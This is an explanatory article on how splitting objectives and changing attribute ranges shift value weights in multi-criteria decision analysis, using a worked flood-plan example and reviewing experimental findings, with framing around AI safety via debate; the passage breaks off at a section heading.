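# How splitting objectives and changing ranges shift value weights in human judgment and AI debate

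## What a value weight measures and what should leave it unchanged

A value weight is a number that records how much one objective counts relative to the others in a decision. Decision analysts, who help people choose when their aims conflict, use these weights to compare options that differ in several ways. They derive the weights from people's answers to questions, and those answers depend partly on whether a question names an objective whole or in parts and on how wide a range of outcomes it covers. This matters whenever one party describes a decision and another makes it, as when AI systems argue before a judge.

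Suppose a town must choose between two flood plans. Plan A costs 100 million and Plan B costs 140 million. Plan B protects the town better, and the two plans are equally good for the river's wildlife. Two AI systems debate, one arguing for each plan, and a judge (a person or another AI model) reads the debate and picks a plan.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge unaided. Two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true, useful information. Because one system wins only if the other loses, each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The systems' reward during training depends on the human's verdict, so Buhl and colleagues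 (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list good human input among the assumptions needed to argue that such training is safe. There is some evidence that debate helps people judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges.

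Those claims were true or false, but the debaters and the judge can agree on every cost and every flood forecast and still disagree about which flood plan is better. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge can check each of these points. But Irving and colleagues assume the judge can then rank the two destinations, which requires deciding how much warmth is worth against, say, the fare. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, note that judgments of "better or worse" mix facts with values, and they expect disagreement about what is good to persist even among people who have reflected at length with full information.

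Nobody can score a judge's accuracy on a question without a right answer. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving suggested a partial solution, which is to find some aspect of the question where the answer is clear. For example, we may not know how good a résumé is, but two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name should get the same verdict. Value weights can be checked in the same way. No one can show that 0.40 is the correct weight for cost in the flood decision, but some changes in how a debater describes the decision should not change the judge's preferences. What a weight means determines which changes these are.

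### Objectives, ranges and the additive model

An objective is something the judge wants more or less of, such as safety or low cost. An attribute is the measure used for it, such as cost in millions. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, explains that an objective expresses what the decision maker hopes for, while anyone can read an attribute off a description of the option. The range of an attribute is the distance between the worst and best levels considered in the decision. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe two ways analysts set it. A local scale runs from the worst option being considered to the best one, and a global scale runs from the worst possible outcome to the best possible one.

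In the flood example, cost and safety have local scales, which means the two plans set the endpoints. The analyst fixed the scale for nature in advance, and both plans fall in the middle of it.

| Objective | Worst level | Best level | Value weight | Plan A's score | Plan B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 140 million | 100 million | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | Plan A's protection | Plan B's protection | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
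| Nature | Bottom of the fixed scale | Top of the fixed scale | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores have to express strength of preference as well as order. In Morton's illustration, someone thirsty on a hot day may slightly prefer iced tea to iced coffee and strongly prefer either to no iced drink, and the gaps between the three scores should reflect that. So a score of 0.5 on nature means the judge values moving from the bottom of the scale to that level as much as moving from that level to the top.

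A value weight is the share of total value that the judge assigns to moving one attribute from its worst to its best level in the stated range. Morton compares weights to exchange rates, since they convert points on separate scales into one currency. With weights wᵢ and scores vᵢ, the total value of an option a is

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a).

This is the additive value model. For the two plans it gives

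v(A) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.525

v(B) = 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.475.

Plan A wins narrowly. The plans tie on nature, so the result depends only on whether cost has more weight than safety. Moving more than 0.025 of weight from cost to safety reverses the result.

The same judgment looks more familiar in money. The judge gives 0.40 to a saving of 40 million, which makes each million worth 0.01. The safety improvement is worth 0.35, or 35 million. Plan B charges 40 million for it, and that is why Plan B loses. A figure like this is a trade-off rate, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much must be gained on one objective to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. (British government analysts would keep cost out of the weights and set it against the weighted benefits afterwards. Morton weights it alongside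 everything else in his example of buying a house, as the flood example does.)

A weight therefore does not measure how important an objective is in general. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, imagines a job seeker who calls salary the most important goal but would still refuse a job that pays 10 Finnish marks more and is otherwise worse. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, warns against asking people to weight objectives by name alone, because safety may get a very high weight for sounding important even if its worst and best levels hardly differ. Morton goes further and calls the question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" ill-formed, whereas people can sensibly say how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number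 of lives. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, also refuse to answer direct importance questions, but they concede that the answers people give may reflect something psychologically real, though not the kind of weight the additive model needs.

The additive model holds only under preferential independence, which means that the judge's trade-off between any two attributes doesn't depend on the level of a third. The flood example assumes this form, so the judge must be willing to pay the same 35 million for safety whether the river's wildlife flourishes or dies out. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for the words "it depends", which often signal that the condition fails. Morton describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about the pool once there is a park. The solution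 there is to replace both attributes with what the buyer really wants, which is somewhere to exercise. Other cases need a different formula. Health economists, for example, multiply years of life by quality of life, because zero extra years are worth nothing however good the health. Pöyhönen admits that the condition often fails in practice and that most analysts never check it. They assume the additive form because it is simple and gives the weights an intuitive meaning.

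### Two consistency conditions

Analysts usually arrange objectives in a value tree, a diagram that groups attributes under broader objectives. Safety and nature, for instance, could both sit under benefits, with cost on its own branch. In flat weighting, the judge weights all the lowest-level attributes at once, giving perhaps 0.40 to cost, 0.35 to safety and 0.25 to nature. In top-down weighting, the judge weights the broad objectives first, 0.40 for cost and 0.60 for benefits, and then divides the 0.60. If safety gets seven twelfths of it and nature five twelfths, their weights are again 0.35 and 0.25. Flat weighting becomes unwieldy when a tree has dozens of attributes, which is one reason analysts use the hierarchy. Marttunen and colleagues prefer to work through it from the bottom up, because people then understand the ranges better by the time they reach the broad objectives.

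Both routes should lead to the same numbers, because the weight of a broad objective is by definition the sum of the weights below it. The reason is easiest to see by splitting an attribute. Divide safety into two subattributes, protection of lives and protection of homes. Before the split, the safety weight stood for the value of moving safety from worst to best while everything else stayed put. After the split, the same improvement consists of two moves, lives from worst to best and homes from worst to best, and the additive model values the pair at the sum of their weights. The improvement is the same one, so

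w(lives) + w(homes) = w(safety) = 0.35.

The judge can split safety's weight of 0.35 into 0.25 and 0.10, or into 0.20 and 0.15. The weights on cost and nature stay at 0.40 and 0.25. The plans' totals don't change either, because Plan B scores 1 on both parts of safety and Plan A scores 0 on both. The derivation requires the two parts to cover the whole objective without overlapping. If "homes" includes something the judge had not counted under safety before, the split has added an objective, and the equation no longer applies.

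The second condition concerns ranges. Assume that values are linear, which for cost means that each million counts the same wherever it falls in the range. Let c be the value of one million to the judge and R the range in millions. The weight of cost, before the analyst rescales all the weights to sum to one, is then k = c × R. If the range changes to R′ and the judge still cares just as much about a million, the new weight before rescaling is

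k′ = c × R′ = k × (R′ / R).

When an objective's range doubles, its weight before rescaling must double too. If the town adds a third plan that costs 180 million and whose effects on safety and nature lie within the existing ranges, the cost range grows from 40 to 80 million, and the weight of cost before rescaling goes from 0.40 to 0.80. The three weights now add up to 1.40, and dividing each by 1.40 gives 0.571 for cost, 0.250 for safety and 0.179 for nature. The final weight of cost has risen by less than half, and the other two have fallen, although the judge cares about safety and nature exactly as before. Plan B is now halfway along the cost range, so it scores 0.5 on cost. Plan A still wins, with a total of 0.661 to Plan B's 0.625, and the safety improvement is still worth 35 million.

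If the judge keeps the old weights, Plan A scores 0.525 and Plan B 0.675, so the verdict flips even though neither plan has changed. Keeping the weight of 0.40 for a range twice as wide halves the value the judge places on each million, which doubles what the safety improvement is worth, from 35 million to 70 million.

If the analyst had used a local scale for nature, its range would have been zero because the two plans affect wildlife equally. By the same rule, nature's weight would also have had to be zero, however much the judge cares about nature. Rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 gives 0.533 for cost and 0.467 for safety. Plan A is again ahead, and the trade-off rate is unchanged.

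A weight should change in strict proportion to the range only if values are linear. Morton's house buyer minds an extra £40,000 more at the top of the price range than at the bottom. Going from £120,000 to £160,000 loses about 30 of the 100 value points, while going from £180,000 to £220,000 loses 50. If this buyer's range is cut from the full £100,000 to the cheapest £40,000, the weight of cost, before rescaling, should fall to about 30% of its old size rather than 40%. When values are curved, the weight should be proportional to the value that the range spans, so anyone checking a judge's adjustment must know the shape of the curve or have grounds to treat it as straight.

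Neither condition favours one set of weights over another. A judge who would pay 90 million for the safety improvement can satisfy both as easily as one who would pay 5 million. The conditions require trade-off rates to stay the same when only the description changes, and people often fail to keep them the same, according to the experiments that Marttunen and colleagues review.

### How analysts ask for weights

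In value theory, a weight means the same thing whichever procedure produces it, so different procedures should produce the same weights for the same judge. But the procedures require quite different judgments, and only some of them show the judge the range.

Direct rating is the simplest method. The analyst asks the judge to rate the importance of each objective from 0 to 100, or to divide 100 points among the objectives. The flood judge might answer 40, 35 and 25. In a variant called SMART, the judge gives 10 points to the least important objective and rates the others relative to it. The question normally doesn't include a range, so a judge who hears only "cost" and "safety" must assume a range of their own or answer without one.

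In swing weighting, the analyst starts from an imaginary plan with every attribute at its worst level (140 million, Plan A's protection and the bottom of the nature scale) and asks which attribute the judge would move to its best level first. If the judge picks cost, that swing gets 100 points, and the judge rates the others as a proportion of it, perhaps 87.5 for safety and 62.5 for nature. Dividing each by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The range is part of the question, because the judge is rating the move from 140 million down to 100 million, not cost in general.

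In a trade-off question, the judge matches two options. One plan costs 100 million and gives the poorer protection, and the other costs 140 million and gives the better protection. Both have the same effect on nature. The flood judge prefers the cheaper plan, so the analyst raises its price until the judge no longer cares which plan the town builds. This happens at 105 million, so the better protection is worth 35 million to this judge, the difference between 105 and 140 million. Because the cost range is 40 million, the weight of safety must be 35/40 of the weight of cost, which matches the judge's weights of 0.35 and 0.40. This procedure also makes the range explicit, and it gives the trade-off rate directly, but it needs an attribute that the analyst can adjust in small steps, such as cost.

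In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the judge compares objectives two at a time, saying which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A calculation then turns the comparisons into weights. Marttunen and colleagues point out that the comparisons typically do not mention ranges. The scale is also coarse where many judgments fall. Pöyhönen observes that going from 1 to 2 changes the weights far more than going from 8 to 9. With two objectives, the first step raises the larger weight from 0.50 to 0.67, and the second raises it from 0.89 to 0.90. The flood judge's ratio of cost to safety is about 1.14, which the scale's whole numbers cannot express, and an answer of 1 would make the two plans tie.

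## How splitting an objective raises its weight

Splitting safety into protection of lives and protection of homes should leave its total weight at 0.35, but in experiments the parts of a split objective often together get more weight than the undivided objective. This increase is the splitting effect. Most researchers who study it call it the splitting bias, which implies that it is an error.

### The 1988 experiments

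In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the attributes in value trees with three objectives and three to six attributes. The three-attribute tree had one attribute per objective, the four-attribute tree split one objective into two attributes, and the larger trees added more detail. A consistent person would give each objective the same total weight in every tree. The participants instead gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of the tree.

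The effect appeared with several weighting techniques. In some, such as direct rating, people consider the attributes one by one. In others, they make holistic judgments, evaluating complete options, and the analyst infers the weights that would explain their evaluations. The flood judge, for instance, might rate a dozen imaginary plans, each with a stated cost, level of protection and effect on wildlife, without ever saying how much cost matters. Weber and colleagues found a somewhat smaller effect with holistic judgments, so assigning numbers attribute by attribute probably makes the effect worse but can't be the whole cause. This matters for debate because a judge who simply picks a plan is also making a holistic judgment.

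Borcherding and von Winterfeldt published a second set of experiments in the same year. They also found that people weighted split and unsplit objectives differently, and that in top-down weighting an objective gets more weight when it sits higher in the tree, according to Marttunen and colleagues. Their review covers five studies of splitting, published between 1988 and 2008, and all five reported a difference between the split and unsplit weights. The evidence comes from flat weighting, and much of it from students making hypothetical decisions, who may have had little reason to think hard about their preferences.

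*The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) studied a real decision about how to regulate a system of lakes and rivers. Local residents and university students weighted the same concerns in differently structured trees. Nearly all the residents gave a concern more weight when it was split. The total weight they gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of subattributes in it, roughly as it would if people gave every item on a list a similar number of points. Most of the students avoided this bias, but the experiment also tested whether instruction could remove it, and Marttunen and colleagues mention that some students treated the task as a calculation exercise aimed at keeping the bias small. The residents are probably the better guide to how people answer when consistency isn't the goal.

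### What group averages can hide

In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) objected that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from weights averaged over large groups. An average may not match any one person's weights, and it tends towards even weights because people's disagreements cancel out.

Suppose three judges weight cost, safety and nature. Each gives 0.60 to a different favourite and 0.20 to each of the other two, so the average weight of every objective is one third. Now suppose four judges weight a list that splits safety into lives and homes, and again each has a different favourite. The average weight of every item is one quarter, so the group's total for safety rises from one third to one half. Every judge had a strong favourite, but anyone who saw only the averages might conclude that people spread their weights evenly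 over whatever list they get.

In a real case that Pöyhönen describes, the tree had one objective with two subattributes and another with four. On average, people gave the four-part objective about half the weight when they judged it as a single item, but a total of 0.64 when they weighted its parts. One person, however, was nearly consistent, giving it 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts.

This objection has a limit, because if each person's weights for the parts add up to that person's weight for the whole, the group's averages must add up as well. So when the same people weight both trees, a rise in the average means that at least some of them gave the split objective more weight. The average doesn't show how many did, or whether others gave it less. Among ten judges, an average rise of 0.04 could come from all ten adding 0.04, or from two adding 0.20 and eight changing nothing. When different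 groups weight the two trees, as in the invented example, some of the gap may come from differences between the people in each group.

Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen then studied individuals' weights in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001). Individuals did change their weights when the tree changed, so the effect wasn't just a product of averaging. But dividing an attribute could lower its total weight as well as raise it, depending on the person and the structure of the tree, and sometimes even the order of importance changed. This fits poorly with the results from the lake residents, nearly all of whom moved the same way. The safest reading is that splitting tends to raise an objective's weight across a group, but may not do so for a particular judge.

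### Salience

Weber and colleagues explain their result by salience and availability. Spelling out an objective makes people notice it more and think of it more easily. A judge who reads "safety" may think only of drowning, but reading "protection of homes" also brings to mind families living in temporary housing for a year.

People do overlook things that matter to them. Morton and Fasolo describe experiments in which people asked to list their objectives for a decision named only about half as many as they recognised as relevant when shown a list. If salience causes the splitting effect, splitting should add a lot of weight when the parts remind the judge of something overlooked, and very little when the judge already had them in mind. Two dull parts should add less weight than two vivid ones. A fall in weight would be hard to explain by salience, unless the parts sounded less serious than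 the whole.

Some evidence links attention to weight. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 30 people chose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion. Models that used these viewing times and the speed of each choice matched people's preferences better than models that used the choices alone. But people may look longer at what they already care about, so this doesn't show that drawing attention to an objective raises its weight.

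A related explanation is that people don't fully adjust weights for the size of an improvement. Protecting homes is a smaller improvement than protecting both lives and homes, so it should get less weight than safety as a whole. Someone who responds to the label "homes" without considering how much protection is at stake will reduce the weight too little, and the parts' weights will add up to more than the weight of the whole. Marttunen and colleagues note that this incomplete adjustment can account for the splitting effect. If so, the effect should shrink when the question states exactly how much each part would improve.

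### Starting from equal shares

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), Jacobi and Hobbs propose that people first divide the weight equally among the attributes in each group of the tree, then adjust towards their actual preferences but stop too early. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment. It leaves the weights closer together than the person's preferences warrant, and it raises a split objective's total weight because each new part starts with an equal share. Jacobi and Hobbs tested the idea on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once in a flat list and once through a hierarchy. Their weights showed the predicted bias.

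A simplified version of the model is enough to reverse the verdict on the flood plans. Suppose the judge stops exactly halfway between the equal share and the considered weight, meaning the weight the judge would reach by adjusting fully:

stated weight = ½ × equal share + ½ × considered weight.

Take the flood judge's original weights as the considered ones. With three items on the list, the equal share is 0.333, so the judge states

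cost = ½ × 0.333 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.367

safety = ½ × 0.333 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.342

nature = ½ × 0.333 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.292.

Plan A still wins, by 0.513 to 0.488. Now split safety into lives and homes. The list has four items and the equal share drops to 0.25. Safety receives two of these shares, while its considered weight is still 0.35 in total:

cost = ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.325

safety = ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.35 = 0.425

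nature = ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.250.

Plan B now wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Before the split, the stated weights implied that the better protection was worth about 37 million, less than the 40 million it costs under Plan B. After the split, they imply about 52 million, even though the judge has received no new information about either plan.

The same rule works for any list. Let *a* be the pull of the equal share (½ above), *n* the number of attributes before the split and *m* the number of parts. The total weight of the split objective then rises by

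*a* × (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) / [*n*(*n* + *m* − 1)].

In the flood example, splitting safety into two parts adds 0.083 to its weight, three parts add 0.133 and four parts add 0.167, so each extra part adds less than the one before. The formula doesn't include the considered weight, so an objective the judge barely cares about would gain as much from a split as the judge's favourite. The two plans are so close that splitting safety in two reverses the verdict even when the pull of the equal share, *a*, is well below one half, as long as it exceeds one sixth.

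Jacobi and Hobbs used their model to estimate the bias from people's answers and to correct it, rather than assuming that everyone stops halfway. The figure of one half simplifies the arithmetic but has no experimental support. Jacobi and Hobbs's model also applies equal shares within each group of the tree, so it covers top-down weighting, whereas the rule above covers only a flat list.

Other experiments also point to weights that are too even. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) reviews earlier work by Rezaei that used tasks with known true weights. With both SMART and swing weighting, people gave the less important attributes too much weight and the more important ones too little. Rezaei attributes this error to the attribute each method makes people start from, rather than to an equal division. Sun and colleagues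 then ran their own experiment with 336 people choosing an apartment, and found that even trade-off questions gave different weights depending on which attribute the analyst compared the others with. So people do adjust too little from a starting point, but an equal division is only one of the starting points they use.

A judge who starts from equal shares and stops adjusting too early gives weights that are too even but not equal, and the ratio between the largest and smallest weights can still grow when an objective is split. If the flood judge's considered weights for lives and homes are 0.20 and 0.15, the halfway rule gives a ratio of about 1.3 before the split and about 1.6 after it, because the list now includes smaller items. Early stopping can therefore fit two findings that seem to count against equal shares. In the 1988 experiment by Weber and colleagues, participants did not spread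 their weights evenly, and the ratio between their largest and smallest weights grew considerably as the number of objectives increased. Marttunen and colleagues examined 96 sets of weights from ten environmental and energy decisions and found no evidence of equal weighting among the main objectives.

### Answers that reflect only rank

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen explain the effect differently, by how people choose numbers. Value theory treats points as proportions, but Pöyhönen found that people don't use them this way. They start from the number the method gives them and move away from it in nearly even steps, so their answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes.

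In Pöyhönen's example, a person who starts from SMART's 10 points gives four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70 points. Starting from swing weighting's 100, the same person may give them 70, 80, 90 and 100. The order is the same, but after the analyst divides each score by the total, the top attribute's weight is 0.50 in the first case and 0.29 in the second.

Splitting causes trouble for such a person because the weights have to sum to one. A new item gets the points for its place in the order, and dividing by the larger total then changes every other weight. Suppose again that the flood judge's considered weights are 0.20 for lives and 0.15 for homes. The split changes the order from cost, safety and nature to cost, nature, lives and homes. A judge who spaces points closely might give the three items 100, 90 and 80, and then give the four items 100, 90, 80 and 70. A judge who spaces points widely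 might give 40, 20 and 10, and then 70, 40, 20 and 10.

| How the judge answers | Cost before split | Cost after split | Safety before split | Safety after split | Winner after split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.350 | Plan A |
| Halfway from equal shares | 0.367 | 0.325 | 0.342 | 0.425 | Plan B |
| Rank only, close points | 0.370 | 0.294 | 0.333 | 0.441 | Plan B |
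| Rank only, wide points | 0.571 | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.214 | Plan A |

Close points raise safety's weight even more than the halfway rule did. Wide points lower it, because both parts of safety now rank below nature. If the judge had ranked both parts above nature, wide points would have raised safety's weight from 0.286 to 0.429. So under this explanation, the total can rise or fall, depending on how far apart the judge spaces the points and where the parts rank. The explanation also implies that splitting safety can change the relative weights of other objectives. In the last row of the table, cost has four times the weight of nature before the split and less than twice its weight afterwards.

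In some methods, splitting an objective raises its weight because of how the weights are calculated. SMARTER, a simplified variant of SMART, calculates weights from a ranking alone. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen show that dividing an attribute can therefore bias the weights even when a person's judgments are perfectly consistent.

The experiment with individuals fits the rank explanation better than the other two. Some objectives' totals fell after splitting, but under the halfway rule, splitting an objective in a flat list always raises its total, and salience should normally raise it too. This isn't decisive, because people who answer a little differently each time will produce some falls by chance. Better evidence comes from Pöyhönen's report that the participants clearly favoured certain sets of numbers, as people had in the comparison of weighting methods.

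Salience fits the 1988 holistic judgments better. People who evaluate whole options don't divide weight among attributes or give them points, so equal shares and rank-based points shouldn't affect them, at least in the simple versions above. But they do read the longer description, and they still showed some of the effect. The most likely conclusion is that splitting works in more than one way, and that the mix depends on the judge's task. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's explanation should matter most when a judge fills in scores, and salience when a judge reads a description and chooses.

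### Two similar effects in judgments of risk

Splitting something into parts also changes judgments other than value weights. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler showed that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen, which they called unpacking. Morton and Fasolo attribute both this effect and the effect of splitting objectives to partition dependence, a general tendency to spread weight, value or probability fairly evenly over the categories presented.

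In the flood decision, dividing safety into lives and homes would change how much the judge cares about protection. Dividing "a serious flood" into spring melt, a coastal storm and a failed dam would change how likely the judge thinks a flood is, and so how much protection Plan B seems to provide. Of the two, the judge can check only the likelihood against flood records.

Splitting can also change choices between gambles. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, ran an online experiment with 400 people, who had money at stake. Participants saw two gambles in a table where each column was a possible outcome and its width showed the probability. In one of the paper's illustrations, gamble A pays 20 with 40% probability and gamble B pays 15 with 60% probability. Cutting the 60% column into two 30% columns, each paying 15 for B, doesn't change either gamble.

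In the experiment, Guhling and Römeis always split the outcome that favoured the safer gamble. The first split raised the share of people choosing that gamble by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added another 6 to 7 points, and further splits had little effect. When they moved part of the split outcome to the far right of the table, the effect was about 9 points smaller than with a split that left everything in place. People seem to pay less attention to the right-hand side, which suggests that where a debater lists the parts of an objective could matter, as well as how many parts there are.

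Guhling and Römeis explain their results with a model that gives each column some weight just for being a column, plus more according to its probability and position. Apart from position, the model is the halfway rule with probabilities in place of considered weights, and it also predicts that each additional split adds less weight than the last. Their experiment is closer to a debate verdict than most work on value weights, because participants chose between options instead of stating weights. But the table showed every probability, so a split gave participants no new information that could justify switching gambles. A judge who gives safety more weight after reading "lives and homes" may have been reminded to consider homes, which could justify the change.

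## How grouping and hierarchy can reverse the effect

When a judge weights objectives in one flat list, splitting an objective can raise its total weight and lower the weight of the others. In top-down weighting, the judge first fixes the weight of a branch and then divides it among the parts, so adding parts leaves less weight for each.

This example applies the halfway rule at both levels of the flood tree that has cost on one branch and benefits, covering safety and nature, on the other. The considered weights are 0.40 for cost and 0.60 for benefits, and an equal share would be 0.50 each, so the judge states 0.45 for cost and 0.55 for benefits. Dividing the 0.55 in the same way gives 0.298 to safety and 0.252 to nature.

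If an analyst splits safety into lives and homes and the judge weights the branches exactly as before, cost keeps its weight of 0.45. The benefits branch now has three objectives, two of them for safety, so safety's total weight rises to 0.344 and nature's falls to 0.206. Plan A wins by 0.55 to 0.45, whereas the same split in a flat list made Plan B the winner. Cost's weight is no longer protected if the judge sees the parts first and lets them influence the branch weights, so some analysts hide the parts until the judge has weighted the branches.

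A part can rightly get less weight than the whole, since it covers less. Problems arise when branches have different numbers of equally important parts. Marttunen and colleagues imagine one objective with two parts and another with five, where all seven parts matter equally. Each part should get one seventh of the weight, so the larger branch should get 2.5 times as much as the smaller one. If the judge gives both branches 0.50, each part in the small branch gets 0.25 and each part in the large one gets 0.10. A judge who follows the halfway rule gets closer, with 0.196 and 0.121. In a flat list, the same judge would weight all seven parts correctly, because equal shares are correct here.

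In the asymmetry effect, each part gets less weight in a branch with many parts than in a branch with few. To avoid this, a judge comparing two headings has to consider the number of parts under each and all their ranges. Marttunen and colleagues suspect that this is too demanding.

Grouping can change which option ranks higher even when every judgment is consistent. Wijnmalen (2001), in *Improved Structural Weight Adjustment in Top Down Oriented Conventional AHP Hierarchies*, discusses an example by Jonathan Barzilai in which four executives compare two marketing strategies by the revenue of five stores. They agree that a dollar is worth the same from any store, and they weight everything equally at each level, but they group the stores into territories differently. If one territory has a single store and two others have two each, the single store gets a third of the weight and the others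 get a sixth each. Other groupings give different weights, so which strategy scores higher can change. Wijnmalen's remedy, which extends a 1980 proposal by Thomas Saaty, gives more weight to branches with more attributes at the bottom level.

Adjusting for size works for the stores because all five are equally important. In the flood tree, it would bring the splitting effect back. Suppose the judge calls cost and benefits equally important. Adjusting for size gives cost one third of the weight, since benefits has two attributes and cost has one. Splitting safety in two then lowers cost's weight to one quarter, even though the judge's answers are the same.

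### Steeper weights

Top-down weighting also changes how far apart the weights are. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987) asked 37 people without special expertise to compare three energy options: nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. Each person weighted the attributes both through the tree and in a flat list. The ratios between the weights were larger when people used the tree. Marttunen and colleagues found three experiments, including this one, that compared the two procedures, and the weights from the tree varied more in all three.

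Weights may be steeper in a hierarchy simply because the weights at each level are multiplied together. If a judge never gives one item more than twice the points of another, the largest weight in a flat list is at most double the smallest. In a tree with two branches of two parts each, the same judge can give the branches two thirds and one third, then split each branch in the same way. The largest final weight is then four ninths and the smallest is one ninth, a ratio of four to one. Pöyhönen instead attributes the steeper weights, like the splitting effect, to rank-only answers and the fixed total.

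Steeper weights aren't necessarily better. If people spread their weights too evenly in a flat list, a hierarchy may correct some of the error, but it may also exaggerate differences beyond what they intended. An experiment that compares the two procedures can't show which happened unless the true weights are known.

### Uneven trees in real decisions

Marttunen and colleagues looked for the same patterns outside the laboratory. They collected 61 environmental and energy cases from 59 papers. The cases came from 25 countries and most often concerned water management or energy planning. They supplied 230 weight profiles, each a set of weights from one person or an average over a group. The trees had between 3 and 51 lowest-level attributes, and only five trees were symmetrical. Most papers used hierarchical weighting. Only one reported using a flat list, though eight did not mention the procedure.

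The asymmetry test used 103 profiles from 23 cases with uneven trees and compared the average weight of an attribute in the smallest branch with the average in the largest. The smallest branch had the higher average in 71% of the profiles. In 32%, the two branches had roughly equal total weights, so if the largest branch had four times as many attributes, each had on average about a quarter of the weight of an attribute in the smallest branch.

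The shape of the tree also affects which attribute gets the highest weight. In another test, the attribute with the highest weight in 20 of 65 profiles belonged to a branch that did not outweigh all the others. In 17 of those 20, it was the smallest branch.

These figures could reflect a bias, but consistent judges could have produced much of the same pattern. An analyst who divides ecology into nine narrow measures and leaves cost whole should expect each of the nine to get less weight than cost. Marttunen and colleagues say the results agree with logic, because a fixed total leaves less for each attribute as the number of attributes grows. Their example with two and five parts contains an error only because they stipulate that all seven parts are equally important, and nobody established this for the real trees. The participants' true weights are also unknown, and the study did not compare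 the same people's weights for differently shaped trees.

The sample also adds some uncertainty, because Marttunen and colleagues chose cases to cover a wide variety of trees, Swiss and Finnish cases are overrepresented, and cases with many profiles counted more than cases with few. The best support for calling the pattern a bias is that it agrees with the experiments and with the three analysts' experience in their own work.

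### Evidence against equal weighting

If people started from equal shares and hardly adjusted, the main objectives in a tree should have similar weights. Marttunen and colleagues checked this in 96 profiles with two to four main objectives each. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the lowest was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of profiles. They also examined 12 cases where the main objectives were economic, social and environmental, which makes equal thirds an easy answer. Only five of the 55 profiles from those cases had a lowest weight above 75% of the highest.

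The formal test correlated the lowest and highest weights, on the reasoning that equal weighting would make them rise together. The correlation was weak, at 0.196. The ratios are more convincing evidence than this correlation, because weights must sum to one, so a higher top weight leaves less for the rest even when people weight almost equally.

These results are evidence against equal weighting as a general habit, and they also limit how strong anchoring can be. Under the anchoring rule, a stated weight can't fall below the equal share multiplied by the strength of the pull toward it. With a pull of one half, the minimum is 0.25 for two objectives, 0.167 for three and 0.125 for four. An average lowest weight of 0.15 is hard to reconcile with these minimums, unless most of the profiles involved four main objectives and most people nearly ignored one of them. In 13 of the 61 cases, at least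 one attribute got a weight of zero, which the rule doesn't allow, although three cases supplied most of the zeros. The halfway rule probably overstates the pull for many of these participants. A weaker pull could still affect their weights, and some people may not start from equal shares.

Students may be more susceptible to weighting attributes equally. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, tested 146 university students on a choice between means of public transport. They compared five weighting methods, and arranging the attributes in a hierarchy reduced the tendency towards equal weights in all five. The tendency was stronger with direct point allocation, SMART and swing weighting than with AHP and the best-worst method, in which people compare each attribute with the most and least important ones.

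Marttunen and colleagues suggest that the tendency may be stronger in people who have little interest in a decision and no clear preferences. Many participants in their cases were stakeholders, who often cared strongly about the environment or the local community. A judge who first learns about a subject in a debate may be more like the students than these stakeholders.

### Moving an objective up the tree

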